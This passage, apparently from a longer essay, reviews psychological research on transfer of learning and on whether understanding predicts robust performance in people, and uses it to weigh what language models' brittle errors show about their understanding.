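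Two things reduce the difference. First, people rarely discover an illusion unaided, and most of us learned about the lines because someone showed us. Second, language models often have another source to check their answers against. GPT-4o could tell that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme, although it had just rhymed them, like a person who can measure the lines but answers before doing so.

The size of the blind spot also matters. The Müller-Lyer illusion distorts our judgement of length in a few odd drawings but not elsewhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that failure on one task or a small range of tasks does not count against general intelligence. Failures with most of 32 concepts, if they are real, would be harder to describe as a blind spot. And if abilities are as separate as they believe, failure at a single task, such as rhyming, is weak evidence about general intelligence but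 still good evidence about ability at that task.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has the wider abilities that such scores may accompany in people. Mancoridis and colleagues say much the same about exams. Both papers hold that machines have a different pattern of abilities from people, so tests designed for people can overstate or understate what a machine can do. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a strange error as exposing a false appearance of understanding, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat it as what an unfamiliar mind would produce. A system with no intelligence would also make strange errors, so the case for calling a system a strange intelligence has to rest on what it does well.

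### Humanlike, predictable, or a sign of missing understanding

People who complain that machines fail where no person would are combining three questions. The first is whether people make the same error, which error consistency measures. The second is whether observers can predict the error, which Vafa and colleagues studied. The third is whether the error shows that the system lacks understanding. For both human and machine errors, the answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others.

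| Error | Do people make it? | Can observers predict it? | Does it count against understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling 798 odd | Yes | Not easily, from someone who can state the rule | Little |
| A chess master missing the shorter win | Yes | No, other experts were far off | Little, since all found it after one piece moved |
| Turning over the wrong cards in Wason's task | Yes | Yes, for anyone who knows the research | Yes, about how to test a rule |
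| Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" | Rarely | Yes, once one knows that models read text in chunks | Little |
| LOOK-UP giving no distance for 2.5 seconds | No | Yes, for anyone who has seen its table | Yes |
| Rhyming "out" with "soft" after explaining the scheme | Probably rarely | No | Unclear |

The decision to rely on a system depends most on how predictable its errors are. A pocket calculator rounds its last digit in a way no schoolchild would, but this causes little trouble because users know about it. A humanlike error can be more dangerous if the person checking the work is likely to make it too.

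The 1% in the example at the start was only a guess about people. If machines can understand a subject and still have blind spots that people lack, they may make absurd errors more often. If they did so 10% of the time, an absurd error would raise the probability that a machine lacks understanding only to 67% (odds of 20 to 10).

Nobody knows the true rate, because measuring it would require machines that everyone agrees understand the subject. Researchers can still narrow it down by looking for the cause of an error. For example, they could have GPT-4o list several candidates for the last word and check whether each rhymes with "out" before choosing one. If it then rhymed correctly in new poems, the error would have come from how it produced the line. If it kept choosing words like "soft" while agreeing that they did not rhyme, its explanation of ABAB would be poor evidence that it knew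 what a rhyme scheme is for.

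## How far people transfer what they have learned

GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly but then failed to use it. Teachers see something similar when a pupil can recite a formula but doesn't think to use it in an exam. Psychologists study this as a problem of transfer, which means applying what was learned in one setting to another, and they have measured transfer in people for more than a century.

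### Practice that did not spread

Around 1900, many educators defended teaching Latin and geometry on the grounds that they strengthened attention and reasoning in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice improves other abilities in this way. In the first part of their study, six people practised estimating the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. Before and after training, they estimated other areas without feedback. All but one improved more on areas shaped like the practised ones than on areas of other shapes, and some people's estimates did not improve at all. In another part, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s, and did other marking tasks before and after.

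Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share identical elements. The one exception among the six fits this theory, because that person had learned during training that their guesses ran too low, and the habit of correcting for this helped with every shape. Thorndike and Woodworth found no evidence of a general power of attention or observation that practice could strengthen.

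They also drew a more extreme conclusion, that even the slightest change in the material has an effect. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres when judging an area of 41, but 3.1 when judging an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, one such gap could be luck, but the six sets of guesses contained too many for chance to be a likely explanation. If they were right, human performance is slightly brittle even under very small changes.

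The theory's weakness is that it doesn't say what counts as an element. If abstract principles and habits, such as correcting for one's own bias, can be shared elements, the theory permits transfer between almost any two tasks.

### Near and far

Later researchers asked how far the effects of practice spread, rather than whether they spread. Transfer is near when the settings are alike, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of a familiar car, and far when they differ, as when a chess player applies a strategic principle from the game to business.

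Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002) that a century of research had settled little because psychologists were comparing very different kinds of transfer. They proposed nine dimensions for classifying it. Three concern what people transfer: how general the skill is, whether the improvement is in speed, accuracy or approach, and whether people have to think of the method themselves or only carry it out. The other six concern the context, which can be close to the original learning context on some dimensions and far from it on others.

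| Context | From practised rectangles to other shapes | From selling vegetables to a school arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Same | Same: arithmetic |
| Place | Same | Same: the market |
| Time | Soon after | Soon after |
| Purpose | Same | A sale, then a test |
| Company | Same | A customer, then an examiner |
| Form | Same: judging by eye | Spoken prices, then written sums |

Barnett and Ceci considered it a mistake to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Similarly, claiming that a machine does or does not generalize means little without specifying how far and along which dimension.

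### The general and the doctor

The most influential experiments on transfer use a problem that Karl Duncker published in 1945. A doctor cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet.

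In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had some students read a story before trying to solve the doctor's problem. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but every road to it is mined, and a large force would set off the mines. So the general sends small groups down different roads, and they arrive together. Of 50 students who read no story, 8% found the solution to the doctor's problem. Of 47 who read about the general and were told that the story might help, 76% did.

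That result shows that people can use the analogy, but not that they notice it on their own. In another experiment, 27 students memorized the general's story along with two unrelated ones, supposedly as a memory test, and then tried the doctor's problem. The researchers told 12 students that one of the stories might give a hint, without saying which, and 11 of them found the solution. Only three of the other 15 did. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and had not considered the stories, so perhaps only one person noticed the analogy unaided.

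Both groups remembered the general's story equally well, recalling about 33 of its 43 details, but 12 of the 15 students without the hint said they had never thought of using the stories. They remembered what they needed but did not retrieve it for this purpose. Until someone gives a hint, this retrieval failure looks the same as missing knowledge.

The hint probably helped only by reminding people of a relevant story, not by also persuading them that the puzzle had a neat answer and was worth more effort. In Gick and Holyoak's next experiment, ten students read an unrelated story and then got the hint, and none of them found the solution as a result. Bauernschmidt has since replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

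Gick and Holyoak reported in 1983 that people transfer more often after reading two such stories and describing what the stories have in common. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested how long this advantage lasts. Some students tried the doctor's problem right after comparing the stories. Others tried it after spending half an hour on a questionnaire for a different experiment, or a week later in a different room.

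| What people studied, and when they met the new problem | Solved without a hint | Solved in total, after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| General's story among three; minutes later (separate groups) | 20% | 92% |
| General's story alone; straight after | 41% | 76% |
| Two stories compared; straight after | 47% | 68% |
| Two stories compared; after a half-hour questionnaire | 11% | 71% |
| Two stories compared; a week later, in another room | 7% | 47% |
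| Doctor's problem in a textbook; light-bulb problem 3 to 7 days later | 81% | No hint given |

About 10% of similar students solve the doctor's problem with no preparation, so after a half-hour break and a change of task, the stories gave no measurable help until people received the hint. Many could then use them. A week later, the total who solved the problem, with or without the hint, had fallen too, which suggests that some people had forgotten the stories themselves.

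Comparing the stories seems to have helped people notice the connection more than it helped them use it. Among students who tried the problem immediately, 47% of those who had compared two stories solved it without a hint, compared with 16% of those who had read both without comparing them. After the hint, the totals were 68% and 74%, respectively.

The table's last row comes from Holyoak and Koh (1987), *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*. Its 21 participants had encountered the doctor's problem in a psychology course. Days later, in what seemed an unrelated experiment, they had to mend the filament of a sealed light bulb with a laser that would break the glass at full strength. Seventeen of them (81%) thought of using several weak lasers, compared with one of ten students whose textbook did not cover the doctor's problem. Three of the four participants who failed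 could not solve the doctor's problem either, so they had probably never learned the method.

Most people transferred the method without help, even though the time and place had changed. Holyoak and Koh's explanation is that people search memory partly by surface features, and that a laser looks much more like an X-ray than an army does. The students had discussed the doctor's problem in class and probably knew it better than people know a story they have read once, which may also have helped.

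Searching by surface features can also bring up the wrong method. In Gick and Holyoak's first experiment, ten students read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Although the problem ruled out an operation, eight of the ten then suggested operating on the patient or inserting a tube, compared with 43% of the other students. Language models make a similar mistake with the altered surgeon riddle.

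### Training the mind in general

People who teach chess or music often hope that their pupils will also become better at mathematics, reading or reasoning. This is much further transfer than applying a story about a general to a problem about a doctor.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet tested this hope in a series of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. In 2016 they pooled 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren and found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations in mathematics, reading and other skills, enough to move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. But almost none of the studies had an active control group, which spends the same time on another new and engaging activity. Most compared chess players with children who carried on as usual, so the excitement of a new activity or teachers' expectations could have produced the gain.

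Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's 2020 meta-analysis of music training covered 54 studies and almost 7,000 children. In studies that neither assigned children at random nor used an active control group, the benefit to cognitive and academic skills was about 0.2 standard deviations. In the better-designed studies, it was about zero. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed the data in 2022 and argued that a small benefit remains, so researchers still disagree about whether the effect is small or absent.

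Working-memory training has people practise holding and updating information, such as a growing list of digits. Sala and Gobet found in 2017 that it improved children's scores by 0.46 standard deviations on memory tasks but by only 0.12 on other skills. Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted this pattern. In a broader 2019 analysis, Sala, Gobet and others estimated the far-transfer effect of such training programmes at zero after allowing for placebo effects and unpublished results.

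Barnett and Ceci's objection to single averages applies here, because a mean near zero could hide a few kinds of training that work. Sala and Gobet reply that the better-designed studies have very similar results, which would not happen if some programmes worked well and others failed.

These studies test whether practice strengthens a general ability, while Gick and Holyoak tested whether people apply a particular method they know, so the training results provide little evidence about retrieval. They are evidence against treating failure outside a practised field as a sign that someone never understood the field, since a child who gains nothing in mathematics from a year of chess may still understand chess.

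### Arithmetic in the street and at school

Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann studied transfer outside the laboratory in 1985. They bought fruit and other goods from five street vendors, aged 9 to 15, in the Brazilian city of Recife, and asked questions such as how much ten coconuts would cost. The children got 98% of the answers right. In a later formal test of the same calculations, they solved 74% of the word problems and 37% of the bare sums.

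One 12-year-old worked out the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by starting from 105 for three and adding another 35 to get 140. Given 35 × 4 on paper, the same child answered 200. He multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20, carried the 2, and added it to the 3 before multiplying instead of after, so he wrote 20 in front of the 0. He kept track of what the numbers stood for when he used the street method, but with the school procedure he did not notice that 200 was too much for four coconuts.

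A much larger study in India found a similar gap. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, began with 201 children who worked in markets in Kolkata. Researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of two goods, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and paid with a large note. Within two tries, 95% to 98% of the children gave the right amounts, mostly without writing anything down. On a standard school test, 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit.

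Nerves about written sums do not explain this, because the children did no better when the researchers read the sums aloud. Motivation does not explain it either, because when the researchers repeated the study with 400 working children in Delhi, paying for correct answers made no difference. The gap in division may partly come from missing knowledge, since selling vegetables requires little division. Subtraction is a fairer comparison because sellers subtract, or at least count up, whenever they give change, and about half still failed the written subtraction.

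In Delhi the researchers also changed the market problems a little at a time, as others do with questions for language models. The children solved 96% of made-up problems about goods they sold at the usual price, and 88% when only the price changed. They solved 69% of problems with two goods, and 61% when the goods came in unfamiliar units, such as by the piece instead of by weight. A second item adds steps, which explains some of the decline. But a new price makes a problem no harder in principle, and these practised sellers still scored eight percentage points lower when only the price changed.

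The researchers also tested transfer in the opposite direction, with 200 schoolchildren of the same age who had no experience of selling. The schoolchildren did better than the working children on the school test, where 56% could divide, compared with 15% of the working children in Delhi's markets. In a pretend market, however, only 51% to 69% of the schoolchildren worked out the right amount, even with a second try, pen and paper and no time limit. On one market problem, 1% of them succeeded, compared with more than a third of the working children. Banerjee told MIT News that the revelation for him was "that the one doesn't translate into the other."

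The study supports that conclusion better for the working children than for the schoolchildren. The schoolchildren solved 96% of the made-up market problems, compared with 76% for the working children, so their school arithmetic did carry over to questions about buying and selling. But they struggled when they had to carry out a whole transaction. The schoolchildren had also completed about one more year of school, so the groups differed in more than their experience of selling.

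Other research found some transfer. *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, Geoffrey Saxe's study of Brazilian children who sold sweets, found that those who attended school used their street methods on school problems and, to a limited extent, school methods in their selling. Indian sellers also used school methods when they could tell that problems had become unfamiliar, although they knew these methods least well. In Delhi, 4% of them used pen and paper for a single familiar item, and 58% did for sums with no context.

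### The case against transfer, and two replies

The psychologist Douglas Detterman (1993) drew the most pessimistic conclusion from results like these. He argued that people rarely apply old principles to new situations, even though civilization seems to be a history of their doing so. In his view, transfer happens mainly between situations that closely resemble each other. He also rejected many reported successes because the researchers had told people to use what they had learned, which he considered following instructions rather than transfer.

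Detterman is right that the students Gick and Holyoak gave a hint did not transfer the method unaided. But the hint is still informative, because it separates students who learned the method but did not think to use it from students who never learned it. Detterman's conclusion that transfer is rare also depends on how different two situations must be before using a skill from one in the other counts as transfer. Someone who drives an unfamiliar hire car has transferred a skill, though near transfer like this is so common that nobody remarks on it.

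In 1999, John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz proposed measuring transfer by how well earlier learning prepares people for future learning. They objected to the usual experiment, which tests whether people can solve a new problem at once, without books, colleagues or second attempts. Outside the laboratory, people who meet a new problem usually look things up, ask questions and try again.

In one example, fifth-grade children and college students both had to write a plan to protect bald eagles in their state. Neither group's plans were any good, so by the usual measure the students' extra education had taught them nothing useful. Both groups then listed questions they would want to research. The children asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the students asked about ecosystems and what other species eagles depend on. The students would have learned faster because they knew what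 to look for.

In an experiment that Schwartz and Taylor Martin published in 2004, ninth-grade pupils either tried to invent a way of comparing scores from different distributions or learned and practised a standard method. On a later test, the two groups did about equally well on a difficult new problem unless the test also included a worked example that could teach them the method. With the example, pupils who had tried inventing solved the problem about twice as often as the others, a difference that a test of first attempts alone would have missed.

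Transfer is hard to disprove if someone can always say that people who failed were still better prepared to learn. Schwartz and Martin avoided this problem by giving two groups the same chance to learn and measuring which benefited more. Without a comparison group, later success could come entirely from the new lesson.

Another reply to Detterman is based on the effects of schooling. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by one to five points. Some of these studies used changes in the school-leaving age, which made pupils stay on regardless of ability, so the gain is unlikely to come only from brighter people staying longer. If school raises scores on puzzles that no teacher taught, pupils are transferring some of what they learned.

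The skills that transfer may be less general than intelligence. An IQ test resembles school in many ways, since it is a timed set of questions chosen by someone else. An earlier study by Ritchie and colleagues found that education was linked more to particular skills in the test than to the ability common to all of them. A year of full-time schooling also involves far more teaching than the few dozen hours in a typical chess programme. The result is consistent with small, slow far transfer, but it doesn't suggest that an educated person will think of the right method when a problem first appears in an unfamiliar form.

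### What to expect of a first attempt

People who know the relevant method usually fail on their first, unprompted attempt when the new problem looks unlike the one they learned from. In Holyoak and Koh's summary of the early experiments, typically about 10% of people solve the doctor's problem with no story, 30% after the general's story, and 75% after the story and a hint.

At these rates, a first failure is weak evidence that a person doesn't have the general's story in memory. Suppose the person is equally likely to have it or not. People without the story fail 90% of the time and people with it fail 70% of the time, so one failure raises the probability that the person lacks it only from 50% to 56% (odds of 90 to 70). If the person also fails after a hint, the probability rises to 78% (odds of 90 to 25), assuming that a hint doesn't help people who never read the story.

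Failure to recall a known method is a much weaker excuse when the problems look alike. Only 19% of Holyoak and Koh's students failed to carry the method from X-rays to lasers, so by their figures a first failure makes it 83% likely that the person never learned the method (odds of 90 to 19). Many altered questions for language models are even closer to the originals. The infection problems with new numbers, for example, kept both the wording and the method, so human-like retrieval failure is a poor excuse for the models that failed them. It is a better excuse when a model has to recognize a familiar method under an unfamiliar description.

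A fair test would let the machine try the problem, then give it a hint that names neither the method nor the answer, as Gick and Holyoak did when they told students only that one of the stories might help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed a version of this test on the car wash question with the help of an instruction that did not mention that the car had to be there. Mentioning that would have given away the answer, like telling the students to send in the rays from several sides.

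## Whether understanding predicts robust performance in people

Children who can work out prices in a market often fail the same sums at school, and students who remember a story that would help them solve a problem often don't think to use it. Knowledge therefore does not guarantee success on an unfamiliar problem, but people who understand a subject may still succeed more often than people who don't. The argument that brittle behaviour shows a lack of understanding depends on at least this difference.

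### Why the claim may be true by definition

The philosopher James Woodward, as Chen and colleagues summarize his view, holds that understanding how something works means being able to answer questions about what would happen if part of it were different. In a 2016 paper, Alison Hills lists the abilities involved in understanding why something is true. Someone who understands why ice floats, for example, can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case, such as a solid that is denser than its own liquid.

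If understanding simply is this set of abilities, it brings robustness by definition, as on any ability-based account, and the claim explains nothing. Saying "She solved the new problem because she understood it" would be like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, an explanation Molière mocked doctors for giving. Woodward and Hills can be read less strictly, though, since the abilities could result from something else, such as knowing what depends on what.

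Defining and measuring understanding separately from performance, for example as an accurate inner model of the subject, would allow experiments to refute the claim that it predicts robust performance. But the separation is hard to maintain. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and they think we might be reluctant to say this person understands the law. If we therefore require the inner model to guide behaviour, success on new problems starts to become part of the definition again.

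A workable compromise is to measure understanding by one kind of behaviour and test whether it predicts another. Researchers can teach a principle to only one of two groups, or score how well people explain an idea, and then give everyone unfamiliar problems. Any link between the two measures is then an empirical finding. Most of the relevant experiments take this approach, though they don't always keep the measures separate.

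### Aiming at a target under water

In 1908, Charles Judd described one of the earliest tests of whether understanding helps people perform when conditions change. He and a colleague named Scholckow had two groups of boys, whom their teachers judged equally bright, throw small darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so a boy who aims at where the target appears to be will miss. One group heard a full explanation of this bending, called refraction, while the other only practiced. With the target under twelve inches of water, the groups did about equally well. When Judd reduced the depth to four inches, the boys without the theory made large and persistent errors, while the others adjusted quickly.

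Judd concluded that people transfer what they learn by forming general ideas, contrary to Thorndike's theory of identical elements. He reported no figures, not even the number of boys, which weakens the experiment as evidence.

Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried a similar experiment in 1941, using an air gun because their darts bounced off the water. They divided 90 eighth-grade boys into three groups with similar average ages and intelligence scores. One group read an explanation of refraction, and another read the same explanation plus a sentence saying that the target's apparent shift grows with depth. Each boy fired until he hit the target three times in a row, and his score was the number of the first shot in that run.

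| Group (30 boys each) | Six inches of water | Two inches of water | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 shots | 6.03 shots | 3.07 |
| Explanation | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Explanation with the sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

Changing the water's depth is a good test of whether a boy has learned the principle or only a habit. The target appeared about 3.1 inches from its true position in the deeper water and about 1.0 inch in the shallower. A boy who kept his old correction would miss by about two inches, and a shot had to land within 0.7 inches of the centre to count.

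Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded that knowing the theory helps transfer, but their figures support a narrower claim. The boys given the fullest explanation were about 1.4 shots ahead of those given none at both depths. All three groups improved by the same amount, so the explanation helped the boys from the start but did not make them better at carrying over what they had learned. The boys given no explanation also adapted well, unlike those in Judd's study. Only the gap between the fullest explanation and none at the second depth is hard to attribute to chance.

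The groups also overlapped. Two of the 60 boys who had read an explanation needed 20 or more shots at the first depth, as did two of the 30 who had not. We also don't know how many of the 60 understood refraction, because each boy studied the explanation until he said he understood it.

### Explaining to oneself

In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues studied understanding by asking students to think aloud as they read worked examples in mechanics, then giving them problems to solve. The four most successful students averaged 82%, and the four least successful averaged 46%. The successful students had explained the examples to themselves far more, often by working out why a step followed from one of Newton's laws. But because the comparison involved eight students grouped by their results, we can't tell whether explaining helped them or whether good students simply explain more.

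Five years later, Chi and another group of colleagues required fourteen eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation to themselves, while ten others read the text twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the first group and 22 in the second. The students who explained most all ended up with a correct model of the circulation, in which blood goes to the lungs and back before it goes to the rest of the body, but many of the others did not. Students still partly chose how much to explain, so the comparison within the first group has the same weakness as the earlier study.

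Later experiments confirm the benefit of prompting. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a meta-analysis of 69 results by Kiran Bisra and colleagues at Simon Fraser University. Students prompted to explain did better than those without prompts by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, which puts the average prompted student at about the 71st percentile of the unprompted group. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, breaks this average down by task, with gains of 0.79 for students reading a text, 0.48 for students solving problems and 0.36 for students studying worked examples. The gain also varied with the prompt, from 0.87 when students had to work out a concept to 0.42 when they had to justify an answer.

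These outcomes include ordinary tests of what students had just studied as well as new kinds of problem, so 0.55 is not an estimate of how much understanding improves people's robustness. Explaining also takes time that students could spend on extra practice. When Katherine McEldoon, Kelley Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson compared the two in 2013, explaining had a modest advantage on only some of their measures.

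### Looking for a general rule

An experiment that Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo published in 2010 makes it clearer why explaining should help with new cases. People studied eight pictures of robots, each labelled as one of two types. Body shape was easy to notice and matched the type for six of the eight robots, while foot shape was harder to notice but matched the type for all eight. Some people had to explain why each robot was of its type, and others had to describe it.

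The people who explained were more likely to discover the rule about feet and apply it to new robots. Those who described the robots remembered their details better. Williams and Lombrozo suggest that explaining drives people to look for a pattern that covers every case, which is what someone needs to handle an unfamiliar one.

Explaining helps people with new cases when there is a general rule to find, but it can hurt when there isn't. In 2013 Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder gave people material in which the obvious pattern had exceptions, so they could get everything right only by learning the individual items. People prompted to explain learned more slowly, because they kept looking for a broad rule that did not hold.

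### Concepts and procedures in mathematics

In 1999, Rittle-Johnson and Alibali came closest to testing the claim directly. They taught fourth- and fifth-graders who struggled with problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. The right answer is 9, but many children write 12 because they read the equals sign as an instruction to add up whatever comes before it. Some children had a short lesson on what the equals sign means, with no method for finding the answer, while others learned a method without being told why it works.

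Children who were taught the concept worked out a correct method themselves and used it on problems with a different form. Children who were taught the procedure adopted it but transferred it less well. This is good evidence that teaching a concept can make performance more robust than teaching a procedure does. The researchers measured understanding of the concept separately, with questions about what makes the two sides of an equation equal.

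The lesson on the method also improved children's grasp of the concept, so influence runs in both directions. In 2001 Rittle-Johnson, Robert Siegler and Alibali found the same with decimals. Fifth-graders who understood decimals better at the start improved more at placing them on a number line, and those who improved more at this then gained more understanding. Some of the link between understanding and robust performance must therefore come from success improving understanding.

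The benefit of understanding does not always last, either. In 2017, Rittle-Johnson and two colleagues reviewed experiments on explaining in mathematics and found small to moderate gains straight afterwards, including on unfamiliar problems. They found much less evidence for gains after a delay or in ordinary classrooms.

### Students who know the formulas

Physics teachers have found that students can do well on standard problems with little understanding of the subject. The usual test of understanding is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. Its questions need no calculation, and the wrong options are ideas that most people hold before they study physics. In one question, students must say which vehicle, if either, exerts the greater force when a heavy truck hits a small car. The forces are equal, but many students who can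 recite Newton's third law choose the truck.

In 1998 Richard Hake collected results from 62 physics courses with more than 6,500 students. In traditional courses, students gained on average 23% of the marks they had missed on the initial test. In courses where students discussed problems and got immediate feedback, the average was 48%. In an earlier Harvard examination, Eric Mazur's students averaged about seven points out of ten on a conventional calculation about an electric circuit, but only about five on a question about what would happen to a simpler circuit when someone closed a switch.

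Practice on standard problems does not seem to close the gap. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students who estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with the formulas and the mathematics, but still had many well-known misconceptions about basic mechanics. The number of problems they had solved had little correlation with their understanding of the concepts. The study cannot show whether the first few hundred problems help, because even the least practised student had solved about 300. The students' estimates were probably also inaccurate, which would make any real correlation look weaker.

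These results fit the claim that understanding brings robustness, since the students lacked the concepts and went wrong when questions called for them. But a conceptual question is also an altered textbook problem, so a low score on the inventory is the evidence for both the students' lack of understanding and their brittleness. It therefore can't show that one predicts the other. The results do show that people can solve familiar problems fluently and still fail on simple variations, and that this is common among students who pass their examinations. The same pattern in a language model is a reason to doubt the model's understanding, but the pattern isn't unique to machines.

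People are also poor judges of what they understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, toilets and helicopters. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain step by step how a device works and to answer a question about it, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward. They overrated themselves much less on facts, procedures and film plots. Researchers who rely on people's own reports of understanding, as Hendrickson and Schroeder did, will therefore count some people as understanding who don't.

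People who can't explain a device may still use it reliably. Rebecca Lawson reported in 2006 that many adults could not pick out the correct position of a bicycle's chain and pedals, and even regular cyclists made some mistakes. Yet an experienced cyclist can ride a borrowed bicycle on an unfamiliar road. Cyclists arguably understand riding, even if they do not understand bicycles. But a critic who draws that distinction must also say whether a machine's failure concerns explaining a task or doing it, because a failure to explain something would not be evidence about the ability to do it.

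### How much a failure tells when the link is real

In an invented example, 100 students take a test of understanding and then try an unfamiliar problem, and their test scores are strongly linked to how they do on the problem.

| | Solve the new problem | Fail it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Do not understand | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Of the 40 students who understand, 60% solve the problem, compared with 20% of the 60 who do not. Understanding triples the success rate, so a school would be right to teach for it. But 16 of the 64 students who fail, or one in four, do understand. A teacher who knew only the totals would put the chance that a student does not understand at 60% before the problem and 75% after the student fails it.

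A success is more informative than a failure here. Students who understand succeed three times as often as those who don't, so a success raises the chance that a student understands from 40% to 67% (24 of 36). Students who don't understand fail only twice as often as those who do (80% against 40%).

A single failure would make the teacher 95% sure that a student does not understand only if the link were much stronger. If the same 48 students who do not understand failed, only two or three of the 40 who understand could fail, a success rate of about 94%. None of the experiments on teaching found anything close to that. The gap in the table is about 1.1 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve, and prompting people to explain had, on average, half that effect. If understanding had only this smaller effect, about 39% of those who understand would solve the problem, and a failure would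 raise the chance that a student does not understand from 60% to 66%.

This last calculation probably understates the link, because prompting is an imperfect measure of understanding. Some students explain things to themselves without prompts, and some who are prompted still do not understand. The true figure for a given test could be above or below the one in the table. A difference between groups can be real and large enough to matter to a school, but still too small to judge one student's understanding from one answer.

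### General ability as a common cause

Bright students may both understand more and do better on unfamiliar problems, without one causing the other. Edward Thorndike met this problem when he compared pupils' gains over a year on a test of thinking with the subjects they had taken. The subject made only a small difference. The pupils who started with the highest scores gained the most, whatever they studied. He argued that Latin and Greek had once seemed to produce good thinkers because good thinkers took them, and that physics and trigonometry now seemed to do so for the same reason.

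General ability alone could produce the figures in the invented table. Suppose that 45 of the 100 students are able, that 80% of able students solve the new problem whether or not they understand the subject, and that nobody else solves it. If 30 of the able students understand the subject and 15 do not, then 24 of the 30 and 12 of the 15 solve the problem. These figures match the table, even though understanding has no effect on whether students solve the problem.

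The objection that general ability explains the link between understanding and performance is serious for studies that only compare students as they are. These include the studies of Chi's eight students and of the fifth-graders who started with a better grasp of decimals. The objection applies much less to experiments in which the researchers decide who learns the principle. The groups in the air-gun study had nearly identical intelligence scores. The Psychologist reports that better learners explain without being prompted, but that prompting also helps. The lesson on the equals sign is the strongest case, because both groups of children had a lesson and only the content differed. So teaching a concept causes some gain on new problems. The experiments do not show how much of the link among ordinary people comes from this effect and how much from general ability.

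The distinction matters little for judging a person. Even if ability explained the entire table, a student who failed would still be 75% likely not to understand, provided the student came from the same population as the hundred in the table. A teacher can use a correlation without knowing its cause. But the correlation may not hold in a population where the common cause is missing or works differently.

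### Whether the link should hold in machines

Part of the link between understanding and robust performance is not specific to people. A formula relating time to distance gives an answer for every time, whether a person or a machine applies it. If people who learn a principle do better on new cases because the principle covers those cases, a machine that has the principle and uses it should do better too.

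Research on artificial networks offers some support. Chen and colleagues mention a network trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although the inner map that researchers reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets. Keyon Vafa and others, who built that test in 2024, also closed streets in the simulated city. Closing just 1% of them cut the network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, whereas a driver who knew the city would take another street. The network with a faulty map was therefore brittle, as one would expect from the argument's first premise.

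Part of the link between understanding and robust performance depends on facts about people. Nobody can memorize the answers to thousands of variations on a problem, so a person who gets them all right has almost certainly found a rule. A network can memorize far more, so getting them all right is weaker evidence that it understands the problem. People also differ in general ability, and those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Scores on different tests tend to rise together in language models too, since larger models trained on more text do better at most things. This doesn't establish whether those models also cope better with altered wording.

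The results for altered wording are mixed. Romanou and colleagues tested models on four kinds of harmless change and counted the worst loss from each. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.6 percentage points and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.5, which fits the idea that more capable models are more robust. But GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.1 points, more than the 3.6 lost by the open model Qwen 3 32B, even though GPT-5 scored highly on the original questions.

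A high score on the original questions is not a separate measure of understanding, so we cannot tell from these figures whether understanding makes machines robust. Romanou and colleagues do provide a useful measure of robustness. Their brittleness score is the share of the variation in correctness that arises within a question as its wording changes. If two models each answer four questions in four wordings and get 75% right, the score is 0% for a model that gets three questions right in every wording and the fourth always wrong, and 100% for one that gets every question right in three of the four wordings. For real models, the score reached about half. The researchers ran each model only once per wording, so some of that variation may be chance.

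A researcher could compare this score across many models with a separate measure of understanding, such as evidence that each network internally represents how the parts of the subject depend on one another. This would be the machine version of the lesson on the equals sign, and it would work best if the researcher could also train some models, but not others, to represent those dependencies.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that small networks learning addition on a clock face formed a general method well before their accuracy on new sums jumped.

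## How well people notice and correct their own errors

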